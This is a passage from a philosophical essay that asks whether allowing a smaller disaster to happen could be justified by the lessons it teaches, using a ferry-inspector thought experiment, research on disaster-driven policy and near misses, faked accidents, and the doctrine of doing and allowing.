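The estimates for Chernobyl are far larger and less certain. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang, in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), compared how fast countries built reactors before and after 1986. They estimated that the slowdown led to the loss of about 318 million years of life worldwide, mainly through air pollution. That figure depends on how many reactors countries would otherwise have built, and the earlier pace may not have continued, since American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the 1970s.

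This resembles the case of the passengers who take the dangerous coast road after the authorities suspend the ferries. It is not strictly backlash, because closing a reactor does not make a reactor accident more likely. A person who let a nuclear accident happen to prevent a worse one might get the response she wanted, and more people might still die as a result.

Another problem is that people can disagree about what to learn from a disaster, as they did with COVID-19. Soares had earlier used the pandemic to argue against relying on a disaster to prompt action on AI, and he and Yudkowsky develop that argument in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025). Their example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more infectious in the laboratory. Experts were still arguing over whether a laboratory leak had started the pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Soares think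 that even a remote chance of this should have been enough to ban the riskiest work, since few researchers do it and, in their view, it has almost no benefit. In August 2025 they found it continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, and thought the dispute might have become harder to settle because it was now more political.

The United States has tightened its policy somewhat. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy, and to stop funding it altogether in certain countries. The US government acted faster in 2014, when it paused funding for some of the same research within months of laboratory mishaps that killed nobody. In 2026 there is still no international ban, and the United States left the World Health Organization in January.

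This is a weak response, but the case is not quite as damning as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Many scientists believe that the virus passed to people from animals, and to them the obvious lesson is about the wildlife trade. Tighter rules for laboratories may be a good idea whether or not the virus came from one, but the need for them would not have been obvious to a government that was unsure of its origin.

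DeLeo and colleagues studied the early American response to COVID-19, which dominated the *New York Times* and the Congressional Record. By late summer 2020 Congress had passed 11 laws in response. These paid for economic relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes. The government acted very fast and spent more than $2 trillion, but none of the laws was meant to prevent another pandemic. The study covers only the first months, when the emergency was still growing, so it can't show that legislators failed to learn later.

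### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians might have a good reason to favour disaster relief. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes for nearly all 3,141 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more.

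Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had a slightly negative estimated effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a gain of only about 0.1 points from an equivalent increase, though so large an increase in preparedness spending would have been unusual.

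Preparedness was nevertheless much better value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced damage by about $7 over the next four years and by about $15 in the long run. Both figures are uncertain, and the margin of error on the first runs from under $2 to about $13. The government still spent far more on relief, an average of $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million on preparedness.

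They also found that when damage in a county rose, relief spending there rose too, but preparedness spending did not rise detectably. A disaster can also draw money away from preventing other kinds. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government gave large grants to fire departments, mostly with terrorism in mind. Excluding those grants, spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, the year before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans.

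The main challenge comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which used surveys to find out what people wanted instead of inferring it from election results. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% the reverse. Even among Republicans and people who distrusted the government, a majority put prevention first. Respondents also rated imaginary governors. Governors who had raised spending gained over three times as much support if the money went on prevention rather than relief, even though respondents were told that these governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. In a second survey, in 2023, most respondents still put prevention first.

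People can easily say they favour prevention in a survey, so it helps to look at how they vote. Voters approved 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022 (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. The difference means little with so few cases, but the results show that voters don't always reject prevention when asked to pay for it.

Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) presents these findings as contradicting earlier studies. They do contradict the idea that voters don't care about prevention, but they don't overturn Healy and Malhotra's election results, because Gilens and his co-authors did not reanalyse the county data. Voters may want prevention but fail to reward it because they never hear about the disasters it averts, such as a flood that a levee held back. Politicians may also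 misjudge voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research in the American states, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

Lack of information is probably not the whole explanation. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into direct payments to individuals and collective help such as clearing debris, only the direct payments won votes, even though people can see debris being cleared. Voters seem to reward a president for money they receive, and a prevention programme that protected a whole county would struggle to win as many votes, however well it was publicised.

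Gilens and colleagues found that people who had been through a disaster were no more in favour of prevention than people who had not. This is a minor finding in their study, but it is the most discouraging one for the hope that a smaller disaster would teach people to prevent a larger one. The public already supported prevention, and disasters did not seem to have created that support.

### The disasters that nobody remembers

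Safety engineers often say that "regulation is written in blood." Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars, too, now routinely say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They may well be right, but that would not mean that tragedies usually lead to laws.

Suppose that 1,000 serious accidents happen in some period, that 30 of them each lead to a new safety law, and that legislators pass another ten safety laws that no accident prompted. Accidents led to 30 of the 40 laws, or 75%, so a historian who starts from the laws may conclude that people learn a great deal from disasters. But only 3% of the accidents led to a law. The inspector needs the 3% figure, because she is looking at a ferry that has not sunk and asking what would follow if it did.

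Lists of lessons learned nearly always give the first kind of figure. People who work on drug safety know about Elixir Sulfanilamide, but very few have heard of cinchophen, another medicine on Campbell's list, which damaged people's livers but didn't lead to a law of its own. The lists also credit disasters with reforms that were coming anyway. Advocates of a measure may wait for a disaster before putting it to a vote, as Gilens and colleagues suspect happened with some of the referendums. The disaster then looks like the cause of a campaign that had been ready for years.

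Studies that start from events, whether or not a reform followed, avoid the first of these errors. Birkland studied four types of disaster this way, and Healy and Malhotra studied every county for which they had data. Their results are less hopeful than the lists. But these studies are also biased, because they look mainly at Congress and federal spending, and much learning takes place elsewhere. US air accident investigators publish hundreds of pages on a single crash, and airlines and manufacturers can act on the findings without a new law. Counting statutes would miss most of that learning, including the inspections that utilities began to carry out on one another after Three Mile Island.

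### What makes uptake more likely

When people have learned from a disaster, investigators could usually find and explain its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Apollo 1, in which a fire during a 1967 test killed the three crew members. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to its probable origin in damaged wiring and see how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Their design already nearly worked, and they learned from the fire what to change. Six of the seven Apollo missions that later set out to land on the moon did so. People who don't understand a technology can watch it fail repeatedly without learning how to make it safe.

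Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Regulation cannot be written in blood alone* that finding the cause of a disaster is not enough if the public has already settled on another one. She expects that the first reports of an accident caused by AI would blame something more familiar, such as a power cut, and that many people would have lost interest by the time investigators found the truth. She thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would be a sign of danger, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. This is an activist's model and she has not tested it, but it fits the elixir case well, since doctors and chemists identified the poison in days and newspapers named it.

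Surprise can make a disaster either more or less likely to change policy. According to DeLeo and colleagues, a sudden disaster that people describe as unforeseeable has more influence on policy. But the same description lets the officials responsible blame chance. If the ferry's operator can persuade an inquiry that nobody could have predicted the sinking, the fleet may keep sailing even if the public is shocked. The inspector's written warnings would help rebut the operator's claim, if she is willing to let the inquiry read them.

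Having a remedy ready matters because public attention to a disaster is brief. In 1937 Congress already had a bill that had gone through years of hearings, and the Exxon Valdez spill broke a deadlock over proposals that legislators already knew. After COVID-19, governments could easily enlarge the relief programmes, but to regulate virus research they would have had to agree on which experiments were too dangerous and who should check.

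Someone also has to be ready to push for the remedy, and what that person already wants may shape the response more than the disaster does. The United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials had already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an excuse. The attacks also led to tighter aviation security around the world, which was a fair response. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Iraq example as a reason for hope, since politicians already worried about superintelligent AI might use a minor accident, caused by a much weaker system, to win a ban. But it is at least as good a reason for concern, because having an organised group ready to act made a strong response likely without making it the right one.

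These conditions create a difficulty for premise 2 that the ferry calculation left out. The calculation treated u, the chance of uptake, as independent of q₀, the chance of the larger disaster if someone prevents the smaller one. In practice, much of what raises u also lowers q₀. If the minister has a grounding order on his desk and the passengers' association is campaigning for it, a sinking would very probably lead him to sign, but he might well sign next month anyway. If he has no order and nobody is campaigning, the large ferries are in greater danger, but the inquiry is more likely to blame the captain.

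## Whether something harmless could teach the same lesson

Suppose the minister has no grounding order on his desk, and the inspector is right that he will do nothing until something alarms him. She might still alarm him without anyone drowning, by detaining the small ferry, cutting open its hull in front of reporters, and introducing them to the 20 passengers who were about to sail on it.

Premise 4, that nothing less harmful would do as well, is a version of what philosophers call a necessity condition. The lesson of a disaster cannot justify the disaster if a less harmful course would teach nearly as well. The same rule applies in self-defence, where someone who could safely walk away may not shoot. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, applies it to the pursuit of knowledge, allowing an experiment on people only if its results are "unprocurable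 by other methods".

So far, the ferry calculation has compared the sinking only with stopping the ferry and doing nothing more. Without backlash, the sinking prevents a net 20 of the 100 expected deaths. Now suppose the inspector stops the ferry and publishes the reason. A near miss is less shocking than a sinking, so suppose uptake is 0.35 instead of 0.5, with the same effect of 0.8. Then u × e is 0.28, and the near miss prevents 28 of the 100 expected deaths without killing anyone. The sinking leads to greater uptake and is better than stopping the ferry without publicity, but it is still the wrong choice because publicizing the near miss saves more lives overall.

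With these figures, the near miss is the better outcome if its uptake is above 0.5 − 20/(0.8 × 100) = 0.25, so it needs to be only a little more than half as persuasive as the wreck. But what counts as "nearly as well" depends on the stakes. If the larger disaster would kill 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the cut-off rises to 0.475. The near miss then prevents 280 expected deaths, and the sinking prevents a net 380. For a consequentialist, the necessity condition therefore protects the 20 passengers less as the larger disaster grows.

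The inspector can also try again if the near miss fails to persuade the minister. Two independent attempts with an uptake of 0.35 each would succeed at least once about 58% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because a minister who ignored the first attempt would probably ignore the second. A large ferry might also sink between the two. Still, people who say that only a disaster will work have often compared it with the warnings they have already given rather than with the best warning they could give.

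### Why near misses often reassure people

The figure of 0.35 is invented, and research on near misses suggests that it may be too high. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or was saved only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the manager who failed clearly lower.

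In another of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive an imaginary Mars rover through a likely sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reports that three-quarters of the people who knew the rover had survived earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about its past. Dillon and Tinsley think the first group felt safer without necessarily believing the probability of failure had fallen.

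In a later study, *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin argue that near misses can lead people to underestimate a hazard. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 MBA students and people with an interest in risk imagined buying a house in a hurricane-prone area and chose whether to insure it against floods. One group heard nothing about past storms, another heard of a near miss the year before, and a third of near misses in each of the last three seasons. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that those who knew of a near miss bought less insurance, and some bought none. Experts on risk and natural disasters did the same. In a second experiment, people who had escaped by chance before were less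 willing to evacuate.

This isn't always a mistake. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014), in *Interpreting Near Misses*, points out that someone who doesn't know how often near misses turn into accidents can reasonably treat each harmless one as evidence that accidents are rare. Suppose the minister thinks it equally likely that a ship with this fault has a 40% or a 4% chance of sinking in any given winter. If one such ship survives three winters, he should lower his probability that the 40% figure is correct from 50% to about 20%. The inspector has surveyed the hulls and knows the rate, so she attributes the same three winters to luck. Sandman advises giving the audience the rate first and then telling them about the near miss.

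How people describe a near miss also matters. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. The same storm can be described either way, and people who hear how close it came to doing harm take more precautions than people who hear only that it did none. But Sandman adds that, in this research, stressing vulnerability only brings precautions back to about the level among people who heard of no near miss. If that held for ministers, publicising the stopped ferry would achieve almost nothing, and the sinking would again lead to fewer deaths overall.

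If the inspector stops the ferry in time, it looks like proof that inspection works. To present the case as a vulnerable near miss, she would have to show that she caught the problem by luck, for instance that two colleagues had passed the same hull that year and that she was on the pier only because another ship was late.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolinians who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which then hit North Carolina instead. That false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later the same year. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 Floridians as Dorian approached in 2019 and 255 of them again some months after it had missed the state. Their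 average score for worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, but their concern about the consequences and their estimates of the likelihood and cost of a flood did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so the small fall in worry may show only that people relax when a hurricane has gone.

Airlines are closer to the ferry case, since they are organisations that can change how they operate. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) asked whether an industry with very few accidents could keep getting safer. They studied 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to The Enterprise's *BYU study airlines don't learn enough from near-miss incidents*, airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses, but only those with obvious signs of risk. The ferry's cracked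 hull, with 20 people about to board, is at least an obvious sign of risk.

People can also fail to learn from a near miss because nobody tells them about it. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33% of the nurses surveyed could correctly recognise a near miss, and about half rarely or never reported one. In 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain while approaching Washington. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear of it, and six weeks later a TWA jet hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crash led the US government to set up a confidential system through which any pilot can report a near miss, and pilots have used it ever since to learn from events that hurt nobody.

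None of this measures u for a near miss. Most of the experiments asked individuals about insurance or an imaginary rover, whereas the inspector needs one minister to sign one order. The 2014 pause in funding for virus research and the inspections that American utilities began after Three Mile Island are precedents for that. The value of u could easily be below 0.25 for a near miss that she presents badly, but also for a sinking that an inquiry blames on the captain.

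### Demonstrations and exercises

Instead of waiting for a near miss, the inspector could tow an empty ferry with the same fault into shallow water, load it with sandbags and film it sinking.

Demonstrations of this kind have sometimes worked quickly. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and cut its transmission. Within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Two years earlier the same men had taken over a Ford and a Toyota using a laptop plugged into the car, but the manufacturers played that down because an attacker would have had to be sitting inside. The Jeep demonstration succeeded partly because it was done remotely, so that objection no longer applied.

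An audience can usually find a reason to dismiss a demonstration. Whoever stages it chooses the conditions and often wants a particular result, and showing that something can happen does not show that it is likely. In 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers. The film was alarming, but the body that oversees the reliability of the American grid was still pressing utilities to deal with the weakness in 2010. The inspector could make her test harder to dismiss by asking the operator's own engineers to choose the load and the weather beforehand, since they could then hardly claim that she had rigged it.

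Exercises, in which officials act out their response to an imaginary disaster, have a poorer record. In July 2004 about 300 officials in Louisiana spent several days on "Hurricane Pam", a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. They drafted parts of a plan, but it was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. In 2019 the US health department ran "Crimson Contagion", a simulation in which a new influenza virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described shortages of equipment and confusion over who was in charge, and COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

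Both exercises showed officials the right faults, but the officials could not get the repairs funded. The money had to come from legislators who had not taken part and to whom an exercise was just another report. People who have lived through a real disaster may not prepare much better. *Playing with fire*, a study of simulated fires, cites research by Zaalberg and colleagues in which flood victims were more willing than others to move their curtains out of the water, but no more willing to put sandbags in front of the house.

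### Learning from an imagined disaster

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas proposes a "heuristics of fear" that does not require a disaster to happen. He observes that people recognise evil more readily than good, and often discover what they value only when something threatens it. A danger with no precedent doesn't threaten anyone in this direct way. He therefore thinks people have a duty to work out the distant effects of their actions, and a further duty to let those effects frighten them, since harm to people not yet born will not do so by itself. When the stakes are very high and forecasts conflict, he thinks people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one.

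Something harmless can teach the same lesson. Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles, though he had other reasons for signing it.

One objection to Jonas is that people fear what they can picture, and a reactor meltdown is easier to picture than the deaths from dirtier air after Germany closed its reactors. Both closing the reactors and keeping them had bad forecasts, so the rule can't settle the choice until someone has compared the two, and that comparison relies on ordinary estimates of expected harm. Jonas could reply that he meant the rule for threats to humanity's survival. That helps where only one of the options carries such a threat, but it means the rule doesn't apply to ferry safety.

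In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), usually translated as "enlightened doomsaying", the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that people know about coming catastrophes but do not believe what they know. A catastrophe seems impossible until it happens, and afterwards it seems to have been coming all along. Dupuy wants people to take that later point of view in advance, by treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and asking what they would then wish they had done.

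If they then prevent it, the future they took as fixed was never going to happen. Dupuy sees this and leaves a small chance that the catastrophe will not occur. He compares the result to nuclear deterrence, in which both sides stay careful because destruction always seems about to come. But it is hard to see how anyone could hold this belief steadily. People who are certain of doom have no reason to act. If they act because of the small chance of escape, they are treating the catastrophe as merely very likely, and Dupuy thinks that belief leaves people unmoved.

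Such a prophecy also creates a practical problem when it succeeds, because people may doubt that the danger was real. Before 2000, programmers set the clocks on test systems forward to see what the Y2K bug would break, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong when the year changed. This may be the best example of people learning from a disaster that had not happened, yet many concluded that the danger had been a hoax, much as people take a near miss as proof of safety.

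### Faked accidents

A faked accident also kills nobody, and might frighten people as much as a real one. Cappelen and colleagues, in their account of how humanity might come to ban research into more powerful AI, suggest that a near-accident might be enough, or that people who want a ban might fake an AI accident. The inspector could similarly scuttle an empty ferry at night and report 20 people missing.

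If the only aim is to save lives, faking the evidence is better than letting the ferry sink, provided that nobody finds out. The objection to the deception is that the minister and the public are entitled to decide about the fleet on true evidence, and the inspector would take that decision from them by controlling what they believe. Most people would accept lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, but the minister is a legitimate official whose job includes grounding fleets. The deception is somewhat less objectionable because the large ferries really are dangerous, so he would end up with a true belief about them. But faked evidence can reflect only what the inspector already believes. If she is wrong about which part of the hull is weak, a real wreck or an open test might reveal the mistake, while her fake would send everyone to repair the wrong part.

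Suppose the fake saves 40 expected deaths if it is never exposed, the same as the sinking before subtracting its victims. If it is exposed, the minister cancels the grounding and ignores later warnings, and the risk of the larger disaster rises from 10% to 15%, which adds 50 expected deaths. With a chance x of exposure, the expected saving is 40 − 90x, which is better than the 28 from an honest near miss only if x is below about 13%. She would have to invent 20 missing people whom no family had reported, and keep any accomplices quiet for as long as the fleet was in dock.

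In November 1992 the American programme *Dateline NBC* showed a General Motors pickup catching fire in a collision, in a report on fuel tanks mounted outside the frame. The producers did not tell viewers that the testers had attached small rocket motors under the truck to make sure it caught fire. General Motors found out and sued, NBC apologised on air the following February, and the head of its news division resigned. The tanks were a real concern, and in 1994 the US transportation secretary announced an initial finding that they were a safety defect. General Motors settled by paying about $51 million towards safety programmes and never had to recall the trucks. We can't know whether an honest test would have led to a recall, but the faked one let the company shift attention from the tanks to NBC.

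The loss of trust would also spread to people who had nothing to do with the fake. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if an AI system clearly caused it. Once a hoax had been exposed, a company whose system had done real damage could suggest that campaigners had staged the damage, and investigators would have to rule that out before anyone acted.

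## Causing a disaster and failing to prevent one

Suppose the first four premises are true, so that the sinking would save lives on balance and nothing less harmful would do as well. The inspector can open a valve below the waterline or leave the detention order unsigned, and nobody will find out which she did. The same 20 people drown either way. Under premise 5, only expected harm matters, so the two choices are equivalent. Most people would call opening the valve mass murder, but would be less sure what to call leaving the order unsigned.

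Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, as philosophers call it, doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it. The doctrine doesn't specify how much it takes to justify allowing 20 people to drown, so a person who wants to let that happen can't rely on the doctrine alone, even though she would only be standing back.

### Why doing harm might be harder to justify

The modern debate began with the philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which distinguished negative duties (not to injure people) from positive duties (to help them). Foot argued that negative duties are generally stricter. She thought there was something wrong with most people in rich countries for letting people elsewhere starve, but she found it absurd to equate this with sending them poisoned food.

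In one of Foot's examples, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who can't be moved. Foot thinks it would be wrong to make the gas. The objection is that the hospital would injure one person in order to help others. It can't be that the hospital is using the patient, because his death would be of no use to anyone.

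In a later essay, *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot explained the distinction using sequences of events. A person does harm if she starts the sequence that leads to it, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped. She allows harm if she lets a sequence she did not start continue. Foot imagines a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide, who leaves someone else to die because there isn't time to save him too. That seems permissible. But if he is trapped on a narrow road and the driver can reach the five only by running over him, she must stop, although the numbers are the same. By Foot's test, an inspector who opens the valve does harm, while one who leaves the order unsigned allows harm from a fault that was already there.

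It isn't obvious why the difference between causing a disaster and failing to prevent one should matter so much. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole of the extra life lost.

The American philosopher Warren Quinn offered an answer based on rights. *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) defends the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Quinn reasons that if other people may injure or kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, he has no real say over his own body. It seems to belong to the community, which can use it in whatever way is best overall.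 On this view, the 20 passengers have an authority over their own lives that the inspector's sum leaves out, while the way she acts has no special value that could outweigh a life.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not shown why people need a right specifically against being harmed, when some other set of rights might also give them a say. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to show why. She argues that nothing really belongs to a person unless he has some protection against "imposition", the intrusion of other people's actions or needs on what is his. Harming a man intrudes on his body. Requiring him to help others also intrudes, because it makes his body and belongings available to them. So the idea that people's bodies are their own supports both a rule against doing harm and, within limits, a permission to allow it.

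### Smith and Jones

The best-known challenge to the doctrine is a pair of cases in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975). In the first, Smith will inherit money if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. In the second, Jones stands to gain in the same way and goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but as he enters, he sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under, but the boy drowns without his intervention.

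Smith killed the child and Jones let him die. Rachels thinks that Jones behaved no better, and that "I only let him die" would be no defence. Since the cases are otherwise the same, he concludes that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He suggests that killing usually seems worse because killers usually have worse motives.

Foot accepts that Jones was as bad as Smith, but denies that this makes killing and letting die morally equivalent in general. Jones owed the boy help, both out of charity and because adults have a special duty of care towards children, and he had no excuse for withholding it. He and Smith did different kinds of wrong that happened to be equally bad. When someone has a good reason for not helping, as the driver does when she is on her way to save five others, letting a person die can be permissible even though killing them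 would be wrong.

Quinn replies that the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how much blame an unjustified act deserves. The police can justify entering a house without the owner's permission more easily than a neighbour can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by the neighbour. Neither Smith nor Jones had any justification, so the case can't show which of them would have needed more.

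Other philosophers doubt that the two men are morally equal. Frances Kamm thinks that if killing either man would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan rejects the doctrine himself, but he criticises Rachels's method for assuming that a factor that matters anywhere adds the same amount of badness everywhere. A factor might matter only in combination with others. Someone could also use the same method to "prove" that killing is always much worse than letting die, by starting from a pair of cases in which it seems much worse.

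These replies seem good enough to save the doctrine, but they do little to defend the inspector. Foot and Quinn both allow that a person who lets someone die without justification can be as bad as a killer. The inspector's motive is far better than Jones's, because she wants to save people on the large ferries. But she is at the scene, could easily prevent the deaths, and would be disappointed if somebody else did. Her defence has to rest on the good that the sinking would do, and the fact that she only let the passengers drown adds little to it.

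### What excuses a failure to help

People who fail to save a life usually have one of two excuses. One is the sacrifice it would have required of them. In Woollard's main example, Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he drives straight to hospital. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and Bob could stop it by parking his car in its path. Bob may refuse because he would die, but he may not save himself by pushing a boulder onto Victor to clear the road.

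The other excuse is that someone else has a rival claim on the same resource. Foot imagines a doctor who is about to give a patient the massive dose of a scarce drug that the patient needs to live. Five more patients arrive, each of whom could survive on a fifth of that dose. Foot thinks the doctor should give the drug to the five and let the first patient die. The doctor would be weighing one duty to help against others, and may choose to save the greater number.

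Elizabeth Anscombe, in a short reply printed after Foot's essay, disagreed that the doctor must save the larger number. She argued that a doctor who gives the whole dose to the one patient wrongs nobody, because none of the five can say that the drug was owed to him, and it was not wasted. But she added that if the doctor gave the drug to nobody, all six patients could reproach her, because it was there to meet a need and she did not use it.

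The inspector is like a doctor who leaves the drug in the cupboard. Signing the order takes a minute and means an argument with the operator. She has as many forms as she needs, so she doesn't have to choose between this ferry and another. Each of the 20 passengers could say that she had a way to save them and didn't use it.

The inspector might reply that the passengers on the large ferries have a rival claim, since on the earlier figures the sinking would prevent a net ten expected deaths, even after allowing for backlash. But in Foot's example the five patients have a claim to the drug itself, and the doctor withholds it from the one to give it to them. The passengers on the large ferries don't need the detention order for the small one, and the inspector can sign it and keep pressing the minister with the same evidence. If she signs, they lose only what the authorities would have learned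 from the sinking.

A consequentialist will answer that people threatened by the larger disaster lose a chance of living if the smaller one is prevented, and that the source of that chance makes no difference. This position is consistent, but it gives up the idea of a rival claim. On the ordinary understanding, people in danger may have a claim to a drug, a boat or an inspector's time, but it would be odd to say that they have a claim to another person's drowning.

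Woollard argues that people may refuse to help others because their bodies and belongings are their own, but this doesn't excuse the inspector either. The public gave her the power to detain ships so that she could protect passengers, and expecting her to use it doesn't intrude on anything that is her own.

### Between doing and allowing

Leaving the order unsigned may not be a clear case of allowing harm. Quinn distinguishes positive agency, in which a person's most direct contribution to a harm is an action, from negative agency, in which it is a failure to act. But he sometimes counts an object's action as the person's own. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, a man is riding a train to save some people from drowning. He sees someone tied to the track ahead and could stop the train, but he doesn't, because he wants to get there. Quinn thinks that he kills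 the person, because the train is acting on his behalf. If he had left it running for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only have let the person die.

Suppose the harbour master is about to stop the small ferry himself. An inspector who left the order unsigned out of laziness would be relieved, but one who left it unsigned for the sake of the lesson would be dismayed, because she wants the ferry to sail and sink. Quinn's account seems to imply that she is killing the passengers by doing nothing, while on Foot's she is still allowing them to die. So two of the doctrine's main defenders apparently disagree about the case where someone would most want to rely on it.

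Foot also treats removing a protection as a kind of allowing, like pulling out a plug and letting the water run. That can't be right in every case. If a man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up, and his enemy pulls the net away, hardly anyone would say that the enemy merely let him die.

McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, argues that whether removing someone's protection counts as killing or letting die depends largely on who was providing it. If a swimmer is towing a drowning man to shore and has to push him off because he is dragging them both under, the swimmer lets him die, since he has only stopped saving him. An enemy who removes the net from under a falling person kills, because he was not the one saving that person. McMahan adds that the help must still be in progress. A worker who sealed a cracked pipe years ago and now removes the seal,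 letting poison escape, has not merely stopped helping, because the people nearby no longer depended on anything further from him.

This partly settles the case of the pump that keeps the ferry afloat. If the pump belongs to the ship and the inspector switches it off, she kills the passengers. If the pump is hers and she has been running it herself, she lets them die when she takes it away. If she welded a patch over the crack last year and cuts it out today, she is like the worker with the pipe.

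Woollard gives ownership more weight than McMahan does. If a car happens to be standing between Victor and the boulder, where it will stay without any further effort, Bob might drive it away to get to hospital. He allows harm if the car is his own, but does harm if it is Victor's, because he has then taken away protection that belonged to Victor.

Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, object that this sort of test relies on a moral verdict to classify the act, since whether a pump "properly belongs" to the inspector is a question about what she may do with it. They suspect that McMahan classifies some removals as letting die because he already thinks they are permissible. In their view, anyone who actively withdraws working life support causes a death, though doing so may be permissible. If they are right, showing that switching off a pump counts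 as "letting die" is not enough to defend it. The defence has to depend on whose pump it was, who was relying on it, and why she took it. Needing it for another sinking boat would be a good reason, since the people on that boat would have a rival claim to the pump.

The inspector's silence falls somewhere between allowing the passengers' deaths and causing them. Foot's example of allowing is a person who could warn someone but lets him walk into a trap. She also remarks that a man can bring about another's death by getting him to sea in a leaky boat, which is what an operator does if he knows about the fault and goes on selling tickets. Unlike a passer-by who noticed the crack and kept quiet, the inspector has given the passengers an assurance. They board partly because a certificate shows that her department has passed the ship. If she renews the certificate today, knowing about the fault,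 she is helping to get them to sea. If she signed it honestly last year and has learned of the fault since, she is leaving them to rely on an assurance that she knows is false.

A minister who cuts the budget for inspections is further away from the deaths, and nobody may ever know which sinking the cut made possible. McMahan's account is relevant to such decisions because he allows that one person can continue another's agency in the same role. If one doctor connects a patient to a machine and a colleague on the next shift disconnects the patient, the colleague may count as withdrawing help, just as the first doctor would have. A minister who ends a predecessor's programme could also claim to be withdrawing help. But the inspections are paid for with public money, some of it from the passengers, so on Woollard's test the minister may be removing protection that partly belongs to them.

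The reason for the cut probably matters more than the classification. Ministers have to divide limited money between ships, roads and hospitals, and some people will die whatever they decide. Moving the money to a hospital that will save more lives is like giving the scarce drug to the five. Cutting inspections in the hope that an accident will build support for a better system is different, even if the same sum goes to the hospital, because the minister would be counting the sinking as one of the benefits.

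### Duties that come with a role

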